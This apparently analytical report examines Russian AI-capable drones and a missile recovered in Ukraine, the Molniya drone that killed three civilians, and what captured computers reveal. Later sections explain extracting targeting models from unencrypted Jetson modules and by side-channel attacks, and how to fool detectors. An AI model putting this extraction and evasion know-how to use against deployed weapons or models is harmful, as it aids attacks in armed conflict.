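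The V2U's parts are a good guide to how it flies. The portal's entry *Barrage munition with artificial intelligence V2U* (2025) lists Chinese battery packs of 17 ampere-hours, and Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* gives the drone 34 ampere-hours, so it presumably carries two packs. Militarnyi also gives a cruising speed of 60 kilometres an hour and a flight time of up to an hour, which implies a range of about 60 kilometres. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us, estimated a range of 40 to 80 kilometres for the battery version.

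Working out how the drone navigates takes more guesswork. It has only one satellite-navigation module. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense intelligence publishes data on new Russian strike UAV with AI* (2025) reports the agency's explanation that Ukrainian jamming has probably led the Russians to give up on satellites, and that the drone "presumably" compares its camera picture with stored photographs of the area. The drone's good camera and 128-gigabyte drive fit this explanation, as does a laser rangefinder pointed at the ground, which Beskrestnov thinks helps the drone match the height of the terrain. But the drone also has an inertial system, and a pilot can fly it by video over the mobile-phone network, so the agency was right to be cautious.

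The sources disagree about the computer's model number. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the agency as naming a Chinese Leetop A203 minicomputer with a Jetson Orin module. Interfax-Ukraine, Militarnyi and The War Zone also give A203, while Long War Journal gives A603 without explaining where it got the number. Product documents suggest that A603 is correct. The *A203 V2 Carrier Board Specification* (2022) lists three older Jetson types and no Orin, although a later version of the board may have supported it. The datasheet *A603 Carrier Board for Jetson Orin NX/Nano* describes a board for exactly that family. The most likely explanation is an error in the agency's statement, which is the only first-hand source, but this is a guess. The model number doesn't affect whether the drone used AI, but it would matter to someone who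 wanted to rebuild the computer on a bench and run a copied file on it.

The agency was firmer about targeting than about navigation, stating that the V2U can use AI to search for and select targets on its own. Its portal page is more cautious, if SMG Conferences, an organiser of defence events, quotes it correctly. The page describes the drone as able to detect and recognise objects, with "automatic targeting possible".

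Some of the evidence for autonomy came from watching the drones in flight. In May 2025 Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had formed a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk before diving at vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. He said the drones recognised each other by colours on their wings. Photographs of recovered wings do show different colours, and the drones have Wi-Fi and mobile-network radios that they could use to communicate. Neither fact shows that software flew the formation, since human pilots could also use coloured wings. The agency didn't address the swarm claim.

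### The Shahed MS series

On 27 June 2025, the agency described a new "MS" series Shahed that Ukrainian forces had shot down in Sumy region that month. It had an infrared camera, a Jetson Orin, a radio link that could carry video, telemetry or commands for a group of drones, and an improved version of Nasir, Iran's jam-resistant satellite receiver. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, received a list of 97 foreign-made components.

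Two details suggest an early trial. The portal lists the computer as a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit. According to Nvidia's FAQ, such kits are modules on a reference board for developing and testing software, and aren't meant for production use. The receiver also had eight channels but an antenna with only four elements, according to UNN's *The HUR showed the innards of the modernized Shahed-136* (2025), so half the channels were unused if each element needs one. However, a country under sanctions may use developer kits in mass-produced drones because it can get them.

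The agency's view of the drone's origin is unclear. UNN reports that the agency identified the drone as Iranian-made from its fuselage material and electronics layout, with changes that might come from joint work with Russia. UNITED24 Media quotes the agency as saying that final assembly "appears localized", although Russia probably couldn't make the whole drone itself. The experts had had the wreck for less than four weeks when the agency made its first announcement, and the agency said the study was continuing.

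*Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that the drone's AI module compares camera images with "downloaded models" to aim or to select targets automatically. A neural network doesn't compare an image with anything, so the agency may have been describing a neural network loosely. It may instead have meant template matching, an older method in which the software slides a stored picture of a target across the frame and measures the similarity at each position. In that case, an opponent who recovered the templates could look at them to see what the drone was meant to target, and would have no weights to analyse.

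### The intact Geran-3

The best-preserved drone at the Defence Ministry institution, a Geran-3, hangs in a stairwell. It ran out of fuel in 2025 and came down in sand without exploding. The Geran-3 is a successor to the Shahed, with a jet engine the size of a large melon instead of a propeller engine. The jet makes it too fast for many of the machine-gun teams that hunt the older type. DroneXL reports that half the components the agency lists for the Geran-3 come from American manufacturers.

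This drone also carried a camera and a mesh modem, which relays signals from other drones' modems. A drone far beyond its operator's radio range can therefore still send video back through the drones behind it, and the operator can pick a new target in flight or chase a moving one, such as a train. None of this requires an AI model on board. The Kyiv Independent's account mentions no AI computer in this aircraft, and one of the researchers described a human operator who watches a building come closer and knows what he is about to hit. The modem is a simpler explanation than autonomy for a change of target that people on the ground might see.

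From one intact aircraft, the institution could learn which technologies Russia was trying, but not whether or when Russia would use them in quantity. That became clear in the summer of 2026, when jet-powered drones began to attack Ukraine daily. Rozouvan (2026) reported that August, in *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*, that the Ukrainian Air Force put their share as high as two-thirds in some strikes, although propeller versions still outnumbered them overall.

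### The S-71M missile

On 12 August 2026 the agency announced that the S-71M Monokhrom, a new air-launched cruise missile, contains an Nvidia Jetson Orin. OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, identifies it as an Orin NX with 16 gigabytes of memory. Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* reports that the portal dates the module's manufacture to March 2025. Nvidia closed its Russian offices and stopped direct sales to the country in 2022, so the module can't be left over from those sales. Nvidia said that many resellers offer used Jetsons and that it can't track them after the sale.

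The agency said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. Some coverage was less careful. OECD's *Nvidia AI Microcomputer Found in New Russian Missile* (2026), an automatically generated summary from an AI incident monitor, states that the module "strongly implies" AI in the weapon's operation. ArmyInform and OODA Loop attribute 35 electronic components to the S-71M missile, but Levytska (2026), in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*, makes clear that the 35 came from several weapons. ArmyInform's own list includes parts of a Geran-2, a Geran-4 and a Kinzhal ballistic missile. An analyst who assumed all 35 came from the S-71M would attribute to it a radar seeker and a camera that belong to other weapons.

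The agency's caution is reasonable. Cruise missiles compared the ground with stored pictures decades before modern neural networks, and a Jetson can run that kind of image-matching software, compress video or process radar signals. Nobody has published the S-71M's wiring or software, so the module alone is evidence for little more than the agency claimed.

### What hardware can prove about AI

The four weapons differ mainly in how much evidence accompanies the computer. The table lists the conclusions each kind of find supports and the questions it leaves open.

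| Find | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A Jetson module | The weapon could run an object detector in flight | Whether anyone had installed one |
| A camera wired to that module | Software on board processed the images | Whether it looked for targets or for landmarks |
| A camera wired to a radio modem | An operator could watch and steer | Whether software helped with the aiming |
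| Terrain photographs on the drive | The drone could navigate by comparing pictures | Whether a neural network did the comparing |
| A file of weights | The weapon carried a trained model | How well the model worked |

Russia's use of AI in the V2U is fairly credible, because the drone has a suitable computer, camera and drive, and people saw it behave in ways consistent with AI. The evidence for the Shahed MS is the agency's description of the module's purpose, with no published software to support it. Major General Vladyslav Klochkov made a much stronger claim, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, that the drone "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". But the drone carried a radio link that could deliver such commands, and UNITED24 Media noted that nobody had confirmed the use of AI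 to change route or evade air defences.

Hardware is much better evidence of where Russia's AI depends on foreign suppliers than of how its models work. At a briefing in June 2026, Colonel Oleksandr Zaruba of the state institute that tests Ukraine's weapons showed captured drones and their electronics. Censor.NET's *AI implementation and booby traps* reports that the experts concluded that Russian AI systems depend directly on foreign microelectronics, and that every Russian air-attack weapon still contains foreign components. Labels and photographs can establish this, but finding out how a particular model recognises a vehicle, and how to fool it, requires the data on the drive.

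### What Russia does with Ukrainian wreckage

Ukrainian researchers assume that Russia takes their weapons apart too. They told the Kyiv Independent that Russia probably has institutions like theirs, several times larger and with more resources. They offered this to explain why Russia adapts faster than they can respond, but gave no example of a Ukrainian or Western weapon that a Russian team had studied. Because this is an opponent's estimate, it is weak evidence of what Russian teams do, and it doesn't cover what they have found.

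The wreckage also contains signs that Russian engineers expect Ukraine to examine it. They or their suppliers scratch off markings because they know someone will read them. On the body of the Geran-3 in the stairwell, someone had written "greetings to Serhii from the engineers" in white marker. The researchers believe the message was for Beskrestnov, who advises President Zelensky on defence technology.

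Russia's modifications also do not prove that it has examined Ukrainian equipment. One researcher said that the Russians bring in other technologies when they see their drones becoming less effective. They can see that from the share of drones that reach their targets, without taking apart Ukrainian jammers or interceptors.

Iran had already shown captured American drones to Russian experts in 2011. Ukrainian intelligence says technology now passes between Iran and Russia in both directions, so whatever one learns from a captured weapon may well reach the other.

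A Ukrainian unit that loses a drone with a targeting model on board has to act before it has proof of what Russian engineers can do with it, so it is safest to assume that they can do everything the Ukrainian institution does. Documenting, dismantling and tracing a drone takes benches, patience and some specialist equipment, all of which Russia can supply. Russian engineers also build weapons around Jetson computers, so they would already know the hardware in a Ukrainian drone that used one. The estimate that Russia has larger institutions doesn't answer the harder question of whether those engineers could copy the model, which depends on how the Ukrainian manufacturer stored it.

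## Reading the software of the Russian drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Ukrainian officials said they had read terrain pictures and targeting code from the computers of Russian Molniya drones. Ukraine has published less about the V2U, the upgraded Shahed and the S-71M missile, so outsiders have had to guess at their software from their parts. The Molniya drones became widely known because one of them killed three civilians and, according to the officials, no pilot had picked its final target.

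### The tests and the strike of 6 July

The Molniya is one of Russia's cheapest attack drones, a small plywood aeroplane that normally needs an operator and a radio link. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) puts its declared range at up to 40 kilometres. In June 2026 the Russian state arms group Rostec offered the drone for export as the Lightning 13.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Russia began testing a version without an operator in the south-eastern city of Zaporizhzhia in May. Ukrainians had recovered a wreck of this kind before the fatal strike. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a Molniya that hit a Ukrainian facility and held only a camera and a computer, with no control antenna. Levytska's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026)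 reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who had inspected recovered V2Us, wrote on 3 July that Russia was now using the autonomous version "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia.

Three days later a group of about six drones flew into the city. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times investigation, is the main account of what followed. Human operators had programmed one of the drones to fly to a particular gas station and choose its exact target there. It never reached the station. According to Tom's Hardware, it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

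Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Some retellings dropped the word "Russian". The Slovenian article *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, which follows an Austrian newspaper, calls it the first documented case in the world.

Because the drone hit a wall, the strike is poor evidence of how well its recognition worked. It may have detected the station's propane tanks and flown straight at them with a building in the way, or it may not have been searching for them yet. Kramer writes that the tanks were "most likely" the target, apparently inferring this from the software and earlier attacks. Local air defence officials told him that Russia had been aiming these drones at gas station pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centres.

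Some of the drones didn't explode and stayed largely intact, and officials showed two of them to New York Times reporters. Interceptor crews also shot one down, which Euromaidan Press reported on 9 July as the first confirmed interception of the AI version. Beskrestnov noted that the intercepted drone had a separate circuit to detonate it if someone opened the top cover, so that nobody could examine it. Its builders evidently expected Ukrainian engineers to open it, but they left the data inside unprotected. Officials haven't said how the investigators got past the circuit, or whether the other drones had one.

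### The evidence that the drones chose their own targets

The recovered drones had no antenna for a control link, and Ukrainian air defence detected no radio signals from any drone in the group that attacked on 6 July. Together these findings rule out a pilot watching the drone's video by radio. Either finding alone would be weaker evidence, since a drone can carry an antenna without transmitting, and detectors can miss a signal.

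A pilot could also steer the drone without a radio signal, through a glass fibre that unwinds behind it. Beskrestnov warned in July that Russia was already testing a fibre-optic Molniya. But a fibre-optic drone has to carry its spool, and he described the autonomous version as having only a camera and a computer.

A drone that follows a fixed programme is harder to rule out. Russia had long sent drones to preset coordinates without a pilot. NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) summarises a radio interview of 7 July in which Beskrestnov said that the autonomous Molniyas don't use satellite navigation either. Without any outside reference, a heading error of one degree puts a drone about 700 metres off course after 40 kilometres, so it could hardly find a particular gas station. With the terrain pictures that investigators found, a drone could correct such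 errors, reach the station and dive at a preset spot without recognising anything there.

The code is therefore the main evidence for the claim that the drone chose an object for itself. Bondar told Kramer that the Nvidia module "is the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI, but that module, a Jetson, can run many other programs. The list of target types on it is much stronger evidence, if the officials described it correctly.

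People made most of the decisions. They chose the gas station and the kinds of object to attack, and the software picked one object from those in view. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, said that machines were making the decision to strike. Both descriptions fit the reported facts, but Kushnikov's is more useful to an engineer who wants to know what the software does.

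### Who vouches for the account

Most of what the public knows about the software comes from Ukrainian officials through a single New York Times investigation. Meduza, The Insider and Tom's Hardware all repeat its account, so they don't independently confirm it. The Times reporters saw two drones and photographed the computer modules. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, but this doesn't verify anything about the files on them. Russia hasn't publicly acknowledged the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

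The officials have reasons to tell this story, since it supports Ukraine's case for tighter chip controls and draws attention to Russian attacks on civilians. Ukraine also tests weapons that choose their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, said that Ukraine had tried a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. None of this suggests that the officials invented the files. They had intact drones to show, and Beskrestnov had described the same layout weeks earlier.

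His numbers need more caution. He told Radio NV that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month, or about a thousand a day, whereas Euromaidan Press reports up to ten Russian launches a day towards Zaporizhzhia. His phrase "en masse" is also hard to reconcile with Kramer's description of an experimental system, although the drones may have been numerous for a trial.

It is also unclear which drone the files came from. Kramer writes that the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack" was not encrypted, apparently meaning the drone that exploded on 6 July. Tom's Hardware says the same of the intact test drones, while Meduza notes that the wreck of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the New York Times article. A small computer can survive an explosion, but the files would be much easier to recover from an intact drone. If they came from an intact drone, they are only indirect evidence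 of what the fatal one was doing. Which drone they came from hardly matters for judging what Russia lost, provided all the drones carried the same software.

### What the investigators read

One of the two things the officials named was a set of terrain images, loaded onto the module so that the drone could follow landmarks. Military intelligence had only presumed that the V2U navigates this way, and Beskrestnov thought the Molniya's system looked very similar. If the images cover the whole route, they would also show roughly where the drone took off.

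The other was code from which the officials could tell what types of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Reporters describe this material loosely. Kramer calls it "coding", The Insider refers to code that shows categories of objects, and Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, refers to object-recognition code. At least two different files in a system like this could fit these descriptions.

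The list of class names shows what the network can label, which may be more than the drone attacks. The public versions of common detectors can label 80 kinds of everyday object, such as people, trucks and dogs, and a developer who adds a few military classes may keep the old ones. To say what the drone attacks, investigators would also need the steering program, which contains a rule about which labels the drone dives at and how high the network's confidence must be. The officials claimed to know both what the drone can recognise and what it attacks, so they may have read both files, or they may have read the list and inferred the targets from the attacks.

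In either case, someone must have trained this network further to recognize propane tanks, because the standard training dataset for public detectors has no such class. Kushnikov's remark about virtual reality suggests that they used computer-generated scenes.

### What an unencrypted module normally holds

Beskrestnov said that the neural network in these drones is "usually YOLOv5", a public object detector from Ultralytics whose code and trained weights anyone can download. He didn't say how he knew, and "usually" may refer to such drones in general rather than the recovered ones. But YOLOv5 is a plausible choice, and from it we can infer what a module like this would probably contain.

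Training YOLOv5 produces a checkpoint, a file that holds the weights, the description of the layers and the class names. A Jetson can run this file as it is, but slowly, so developers often convert it. They usually convert it to an ONNX file and then to a compiled TensorRT file, as Drexel did for its SCOUT drone.

| File | What it contains | What an opponent still has to do for white-box access |
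|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Weights, layers and class names | Load it with the public YOLOv5 code, which can compute gradients at once |
| ONNX file | Weights and layers in a documented format | Convert it to software that computes gradients and check that the answers still match |
| Compiled TensorRT file | Merged layers and usually rounded weights, in a format that Nvidia doesn't document | Recover the weights from the binary, or rebuild an equivalent model |

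An opponent's remaining work therefore ranges from minutes to a serious engineering project, depending on which file the developer left on the drive. Developers have some reason to delete the first two files, but they can easily forget. YOLOv5's own conversion tool writes the ONNX file first, builds the compiled file from it and leaves both in the same folder. A developer who copies the whole folder to the drone gives whoever captures it the readable version as well. A developer who doesn't need more speed may never compile the network. SCOUT ran at 22.5 frames a second before the conversion, which might be enough for a drone that attacks a stationary tank.

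The same tool leaves the class names out of the compiled file, so the drone's program has to get them from somewhere else, typically a small text file. This would explain how investigators could learn the target types without opening the network.

Even a compiled file gives away a good deal. Nvidia's software can load it and report the size of the picture it expects and the shape of its output. With a picture of 640 by 640 pixels, YOLOv5 lays three grids over the image, of 80, 40 and 20 cells a side, and proposes three boxes in every cell:

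$$3 \times (80^2 + 40^2 + 20^2) = 25{,}200.$$

Each box has four numbers for its position, one for the likelihood that it contains any object, and one for each class. If the output has nine numbers per box, the network has four classes. An output of exactly 25,200 boxes would be good evidence that the network belongs to this family of detectors.

A file compiled with TensorRT normally runs only on the same kind of chip and the same version of TensorRT. This is a small obstacle if the module is unencrypted, because the drive must already contain the right version for the drone to work. An engineer could copy the whole drive to a second Jetson of the same type.

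The third part of white-box access, the input processing, is in the program that fetches the images. If that program is written in Python, as much YOLOv5 code is, it is stored on the drive as ordinary text. A C++ program would be stored as machine code, which takes specialist work to read. The officials could say what the drone was looking for, so at least part of the software was probably readable.

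### Between readable files and the weights

Of the four kinds of access, Ukraine certainly had observation, because Russia had been attacking the city with these drones since May. Officials also report finding readable files. Bench testing was possible because Ukraine held unexploded drones, but nobody has said that a recovered Molniya was switched on and shown pictures.

No published account says that anyone copied the weights, ran the model or used it to compute an attack. Kramer's report doesn't mention weights, and neither do the versions by Meduza, The Insider and Tom's Hardware. Deschide.md's later survey of Nvidia chips in Russian weapons, *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești*, describes the specialists as analysing only "software" and images. It says these findings confirmed the training "without doubt", a firmer claim than any in Kramer's text.

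Ukraine probably has the model. The drone had no radio link, so if it ran a neural network, the weights were on board. If the module had no encryption, whoever copied the terrain images could have copied the weights too. But the explosion or the crash may have damaged part of the memory, or the developers may have encrypted only the model file. If they did encrypt it, the program would have needed the key to load the model, and the key would have been hard to hide in an unprotected module.

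The public silence is only weak evidence against this. On 3 July Beskrestnov said that the Ukrainian military would look for countermeasures quietly, and that he only wanted to warn people. A team that had the weights and was working on a way to fool the drones would have good reason not to tell a newspaper. It would also have reason to be vague about the format, since Russia could respond by compiling the model or encrypting the drive.

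If the officials are right, the case proves that Ukraine could read files from the drones, and Ukraine probably has the model file too. Ukraine could get white-box access from that file only if its format allows it, and nobody has disclosed the format. Russian planners know what they left on the drive, so they can judge this themselves, and they should not assume that Ukraine examined only the pictures.

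### Nets and tilted sheeting

Zaporizhzhia now has nearly 390 kilometres of anti-drone nets, according to Tom's Hardware. People there have also set up tilted plastic sheets around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. None of the accounts links the sheets to investigators finding "propane tank" in the drones' code.

The netting is unrelated to the find. Nets already covered the streets of Izium, in eastern Ukraine, in February, three months before the Molniya tests began (Michigan Public, 2026). They tangle a diving drone's propellers whether a person or a program is steering. In October, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard* that the country had strung nets over more than 1,000 kilometres of road, mainly because of the piloted drones used to attack vehicles near the front.

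The sheeting is more interesting because, according to the Slovenian article, residents put it up so that the algorithm wouldn't recognise the shape of a gas station's tank. A human pilot who saw a few tilted sheets in the yard would probably guess what was behind them. But a detector has only learned what tanks look like, so it may give a half-hidden one a low score.

Defenders could have guessed which objects to hide without reading any code. Russian drones had been attacking pumps and tanks at gas stations, and Beskrestnov had said publicly that the drones were using a neural network and a camera. The class list in the code would at most have confirmed the guess, and perhaps added objects that Russia hadn't attacked yet.

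Russia has tried something similar, though there are no reports that it used a captured model. RFE/RL described Russian military trucks in "dazzle" patterns, which appeared as Ukraine stepped up its drone attacks on supply vehicles far behind the front. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, said that a network learns from labelled pictures to connect colours, patterns and textures with a label. It may therefore fail to recognise a truck that looks unlike the trucks in those pictures.

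Nobody has published a test of either measure. An engineer with the Molniya's model file could run one cheaply by photographing a tank with and without sheeting, from the angles at which the drone approaches, and comparing the model's scores. Without the file, the city would have to wait for the next drone and would learn little if it hit a wall.

### Other weapons whose software someone has read

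Among the Russian weapons in which Ukraine has found a Jetson, the Molniya is the only one whose files officials have publicly described.

There is even less evidence from the Russian side. The best candidate is the Bumblebee, a small quadcopter supplied to Ukraine by a company led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Once the pilot selects a target and presses a button, the software finishes the attack even if the link drops. *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, cites manufacturer's figures that Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025 or 2026 (the report is unclear about the year). A Russian technical report on the drone rated its microchips and circuit boards as equal in quality to those of the world's largest microelectronics makers. Russian specialists must have examined at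 least one Bumblebee to write that, but the passage Digi24 relays concerns only the hardware.

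## Extracting a model when the storage is protected

The Molniya's developers left its module unencrypted, but they could encrypt the next version, and an opponent who copied the drive would then get nothing readable. To recognise targets in flight, the drone's computer would still have to decrypt the model and run it on every camera frame. Someone with a working unit can measure the chip while it does this, or disturb the chip so that it skips the check that protects the key. Researchers developed both methods against smart cards in the 1990s and around 2000, mainly to steal cryptographic keys. Using measurements to steal a neural network's weights is newer and has proved much harder.

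### How a measurement singles out one weight

A chip's power use varies slightly with the data it handles, and the changing currents produce a faint electromagnetic field. Specialists call this leakage a side channel.

The attack targets the convolution, the main operation in most image-recognition networks. A small grid of weights, called a kernel, slides over the image. At each position the chip multiplies every weight by the input under it and adds up the products. It can't do all of this in one step, so it builds the total from partial sums:

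$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j.$$

The attacker knows the input $x_j$ and wants the weight $w_j$. For the first weight, the previous sum $s_{j-1}$ is zero, so the attacker can try every possible weight, calculate the sum each would produce, and compare these predictions with the measurements.

The signal roughly tracks the number of ones in the sum's binary form, or the number of digits that change when a new sum overwrites the old one. Suppose the attacker feeds in 1, 3 and 5 and considers three candidates for the first weight.

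| Candidate weight | Sum for input 1 | Sum for input 3 | Sum for input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101 (two ones) | 1111 (four ones) | 11001 (three ones) |
| 6 | 110 (two ones) | 10010 (two ones) | 11110 (four ones) |
| 9 | 1001 (two ones) | 11011 (four ones) | 101101 (four ones) |

If the signal is weak, then strong, then in between, the weight is 5. Only the third input separates 5 from 9. In a real chip, many other calculations run at the same time and mask the signal, so the attacker records hundreds of thousands or millions of runs with different inputs and picks the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the recordings. Knowing that weight, the attacker can calculate the next partial sum and move on to the second weight. Guessing a whole kernel at once would be infeasible, since nine 8-bit weights allow $2^{72}$ combinations, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

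### What BarraCUDA recovered

Earlier attacks of this kind had worked on microcontrollers and programmable chips. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023), later presented at USENIX Security 2025, reported the first recovery of weights from a graphics processor. The researchers tested two of Nvidia's Jetson computers, including the Orin Nano, the type that Ukraine found in Russia's upgraded Shahed drone.

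| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Number format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Time to record the signal | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align the recordings | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Analysis per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Recordings needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Layers reached | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

They attacked EfficientNet-B0, which has about 5.3 million parameters in its standard form, according to *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024). They therefore recovered about 0.2 percent of the parameters on one computer and less than 0.01 percent on the other. The network's weights were random, so it couldn't recognise anything.

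Even the figure of 9,564 needs some care. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) count 864 weights in the network's first layer and 288 in the second, a total of 1,152. BarraCUDA attacked a modified version of the network, which may explain the difference. Qaiss's group, which includes three of BarraCUDA's five authors, also rebuilt the Jetson Nano experiment as a simulation. Its results agreed with those the BarraCUDA team had given the group when the attack recovered exactly 741 of the 864 weights in the first layer and 220 of the 288 in the second. In both the experiment and the simulation, the researchers used the true values of all earlier weights to estimate the next one, so mistakes could not spread to later estimates, but a real attacker would not have those values.

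The attack also requires a working computer that can run the model repeatedly. The attacker must have an identical board to practise on, and must know the architecture and every input exactly. With a weapon, this means feeding digital images into the computer in place of the camera feed and knowing how the software scales them. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, puts the measurements on the Jetson Nano at about 15 million in ten days, or 17 a second without a break.

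An attacker who knows the inputs can recover 16-bit weights, but usually has to choose the inputs to recover 8-bit weights. With 8-bit weights, the chip adds four products in one operation, so each partial sum depends on four unknown weights, which have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. If the attacker sets three of the four inputs to zero, only the 256 possible values of one weight need testing. Horvath and colleagues made the first layer easier to recover by giving it a single input channel, as in a greyscale image. They did not recover the second layer on the Orin Nano. For deeper layers, they suggested searching for images that produce zeros in the right places, but left open whether this works in practice.

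Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines on preventing physical access and information leakage. This is reasonable advice for a computer in a locked cabinet, but an army can't follow it with a drone it sends into enemy territory.

### The cost of a whole model

A detector small enough for a drone, like the racing drone's, has around three million weights. At the faster of the two rates, analysing them one after another would take

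$$3{,}000{,}000 \times 5\ \text{minutes} = 15{,}000{,}000\ \text{minutes} \approx 28.5\ \text{years}.$$

Spread over 1,000 parallel jobs, this takes 15,000 minutes, or a little over ten days, plus the time to record and align the signal. This estimate makes stealing a whole model seem a matter of budget. Horvath and colleagues took that view in *BarraCUDA*, writing that full extraction exceeded their own computing resources but not those of a well-funded company or state.

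The calculation is too optimistic even if the rate holds. Each partial sum depends on all the earlier weights in the same kernel, and the inputs to each layer depend on all the layers before it. An attacker can work on the kernels of one layer in parallel, but must recover the weights in each kernel in order and finish one layer before starting the next. The smallest network that Qaiss and colleagues studied has eight layers and about 550,000 weights. At five minutes per weight, the work would take less than two days if divided evenly among 1,000 jobs. But recovering one kernel from each layer takes 5,083 consecutive steps, or almost 18 days, however many kernels the attacker works on at once. The only way to go faster is to split the analysis of each weight among several machines.

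The number of recordings needed per layer also grows with depth, according to simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, although *BarraCUDA* predicted that deeper layers would need no more than the first ones. The simulated attacker had noise-free measurements, with which fewer than ten recordings reveal a key of the standard cipher AES. Copying the eight-layer network well enough to match its accuracy took 5,000 recordings, and an eleven-layer network took 20,000. For a network with 21 layers, even 200,000 recordings were too few, and the computing for that failed attempt cost more than $5,000. A small modern detector usually has several dozen layers.

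There are two main reasons. The first is rounding. In the 16-bit format, numbers just above 8 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 or 0.003 to a running sum of 8 leaves it at 8, and two candidate weights that differ by this little produce the same signal. These collisions become more common as the chip works through a kernel and the sums grow. The second is that a network reduces a detailed picture to a few numbers, so the values in its later layers vary less and less from one picture to the next, and without variation there is nothing to correlate. Pictures like those the network was trained on work better than random noise, and an opponent with a captured targeting model would have plenty of aerial photographs of vehicles.

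Real measurements are also noisy. Qaiss and colleagues gradually added noise to the simulation of their eight-layer network. At a level of 16 on their scale, 800,000 recordings no longer produced a usable copy. They estimated the noise in BarraCUDA's measurements at 850. At that level, a simulated attack on a trained EfficientNet-B0 with more than 12 million recordings correctly recovered 293 of the 864 weights in the first layer and 5 of the 288 in the second. They know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a trained, realistic network from a small computer of this kind, and they think better measurements alone won't be enough.

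They estimated the noise indirectly, by tuning it until their simulation matched BarraCUDA's success rate. The claim that the effort grows exponentially with depth rests on three networks and one layer-by-layer comparison. They also used only 16-bit floating-point numbers and say that integer models may be easier to extract. The findings therefore apply most directly to a model like SCOUT's, which its developers rounded to 16 bits, and are less certain for a weapon that uses 8-bit integers.

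In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) report the best result for integer models. They again attacked the Orin Nano, now running the network on its Tensor Cores, the specialised multiplication units that larger networks normally use. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They added up the predicted signal of a whole group of threads that use the same weight at the same moment, rather than modelling one thread, and then combined several such moments. For one weight, combining three moments cut the number of recordings needed to about 10,000.

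*Kraken* gives its average as 100,000 recordings in one place and 300,000 in another, and contrasts this with the "millions" that *BarraCUDA* needed. But *BarraCUDA* reported an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same type of computer, so the improvement is smaller than the comparison suggests. *Kraken*'s attack also relied on chosen inputs, with three out of every four set to zero, and the paper still calls extracting all layers a challenging problem. *Kraken* also reports detecting traces of single weights from a desktop graphics card a metre away, through glass. It describes this as not yet practical, and an opponent with the board on a bench doesn't need it.

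### Partial and approximate copies

An opponent may not need an exact copy. In the noise-free simulation by Qaiss and colleagues, the copy of the eight-layer network reached the original's accuracy of about 84 percent while some of its weights were still wrong. Rounding helps the attacker here because it also removes small errors as they pass through the network.

They also tried keeping only the recovered early layers and training the rest on labelled pictures. The more layers they recovered, the less training data they needed to match the original. Adversarial examples made on such a hybrid also fooled the original more often than examples made on a surrogate trained from scratch. This would be the most useful result for someone who wants to mislead a targeting model if it held for real measurements, but the layers came from perfect recordings. With BarraCUDA's level of noise, the attacker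 would recover about a third of the first layer and almost nothing after it.

Some opponents could get the early layers without measuring anything. *Kraken* points out that developers who adapt an open-source language model often change only a small part of it, so a thief needs only that part. Similarly, developers of detectors sometimes download a public network, keep its early layers fixed and train the later ones on their own targets. If a weapon's maker had done this with YOLOv5, an opponent could download the early layers too and would have no errors from them to carry forward. The opponent would still have to extract the deep layers, however, where the values vary least, and none of these experiments tested that case.

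### Recovering the architecture

The attacks on weights require the attacker to know the architecture, which is much easier to measure than the weights. The order, type and size of the layers determine how long each step takes and how much current it draws, and this pattern shows in a single recording.

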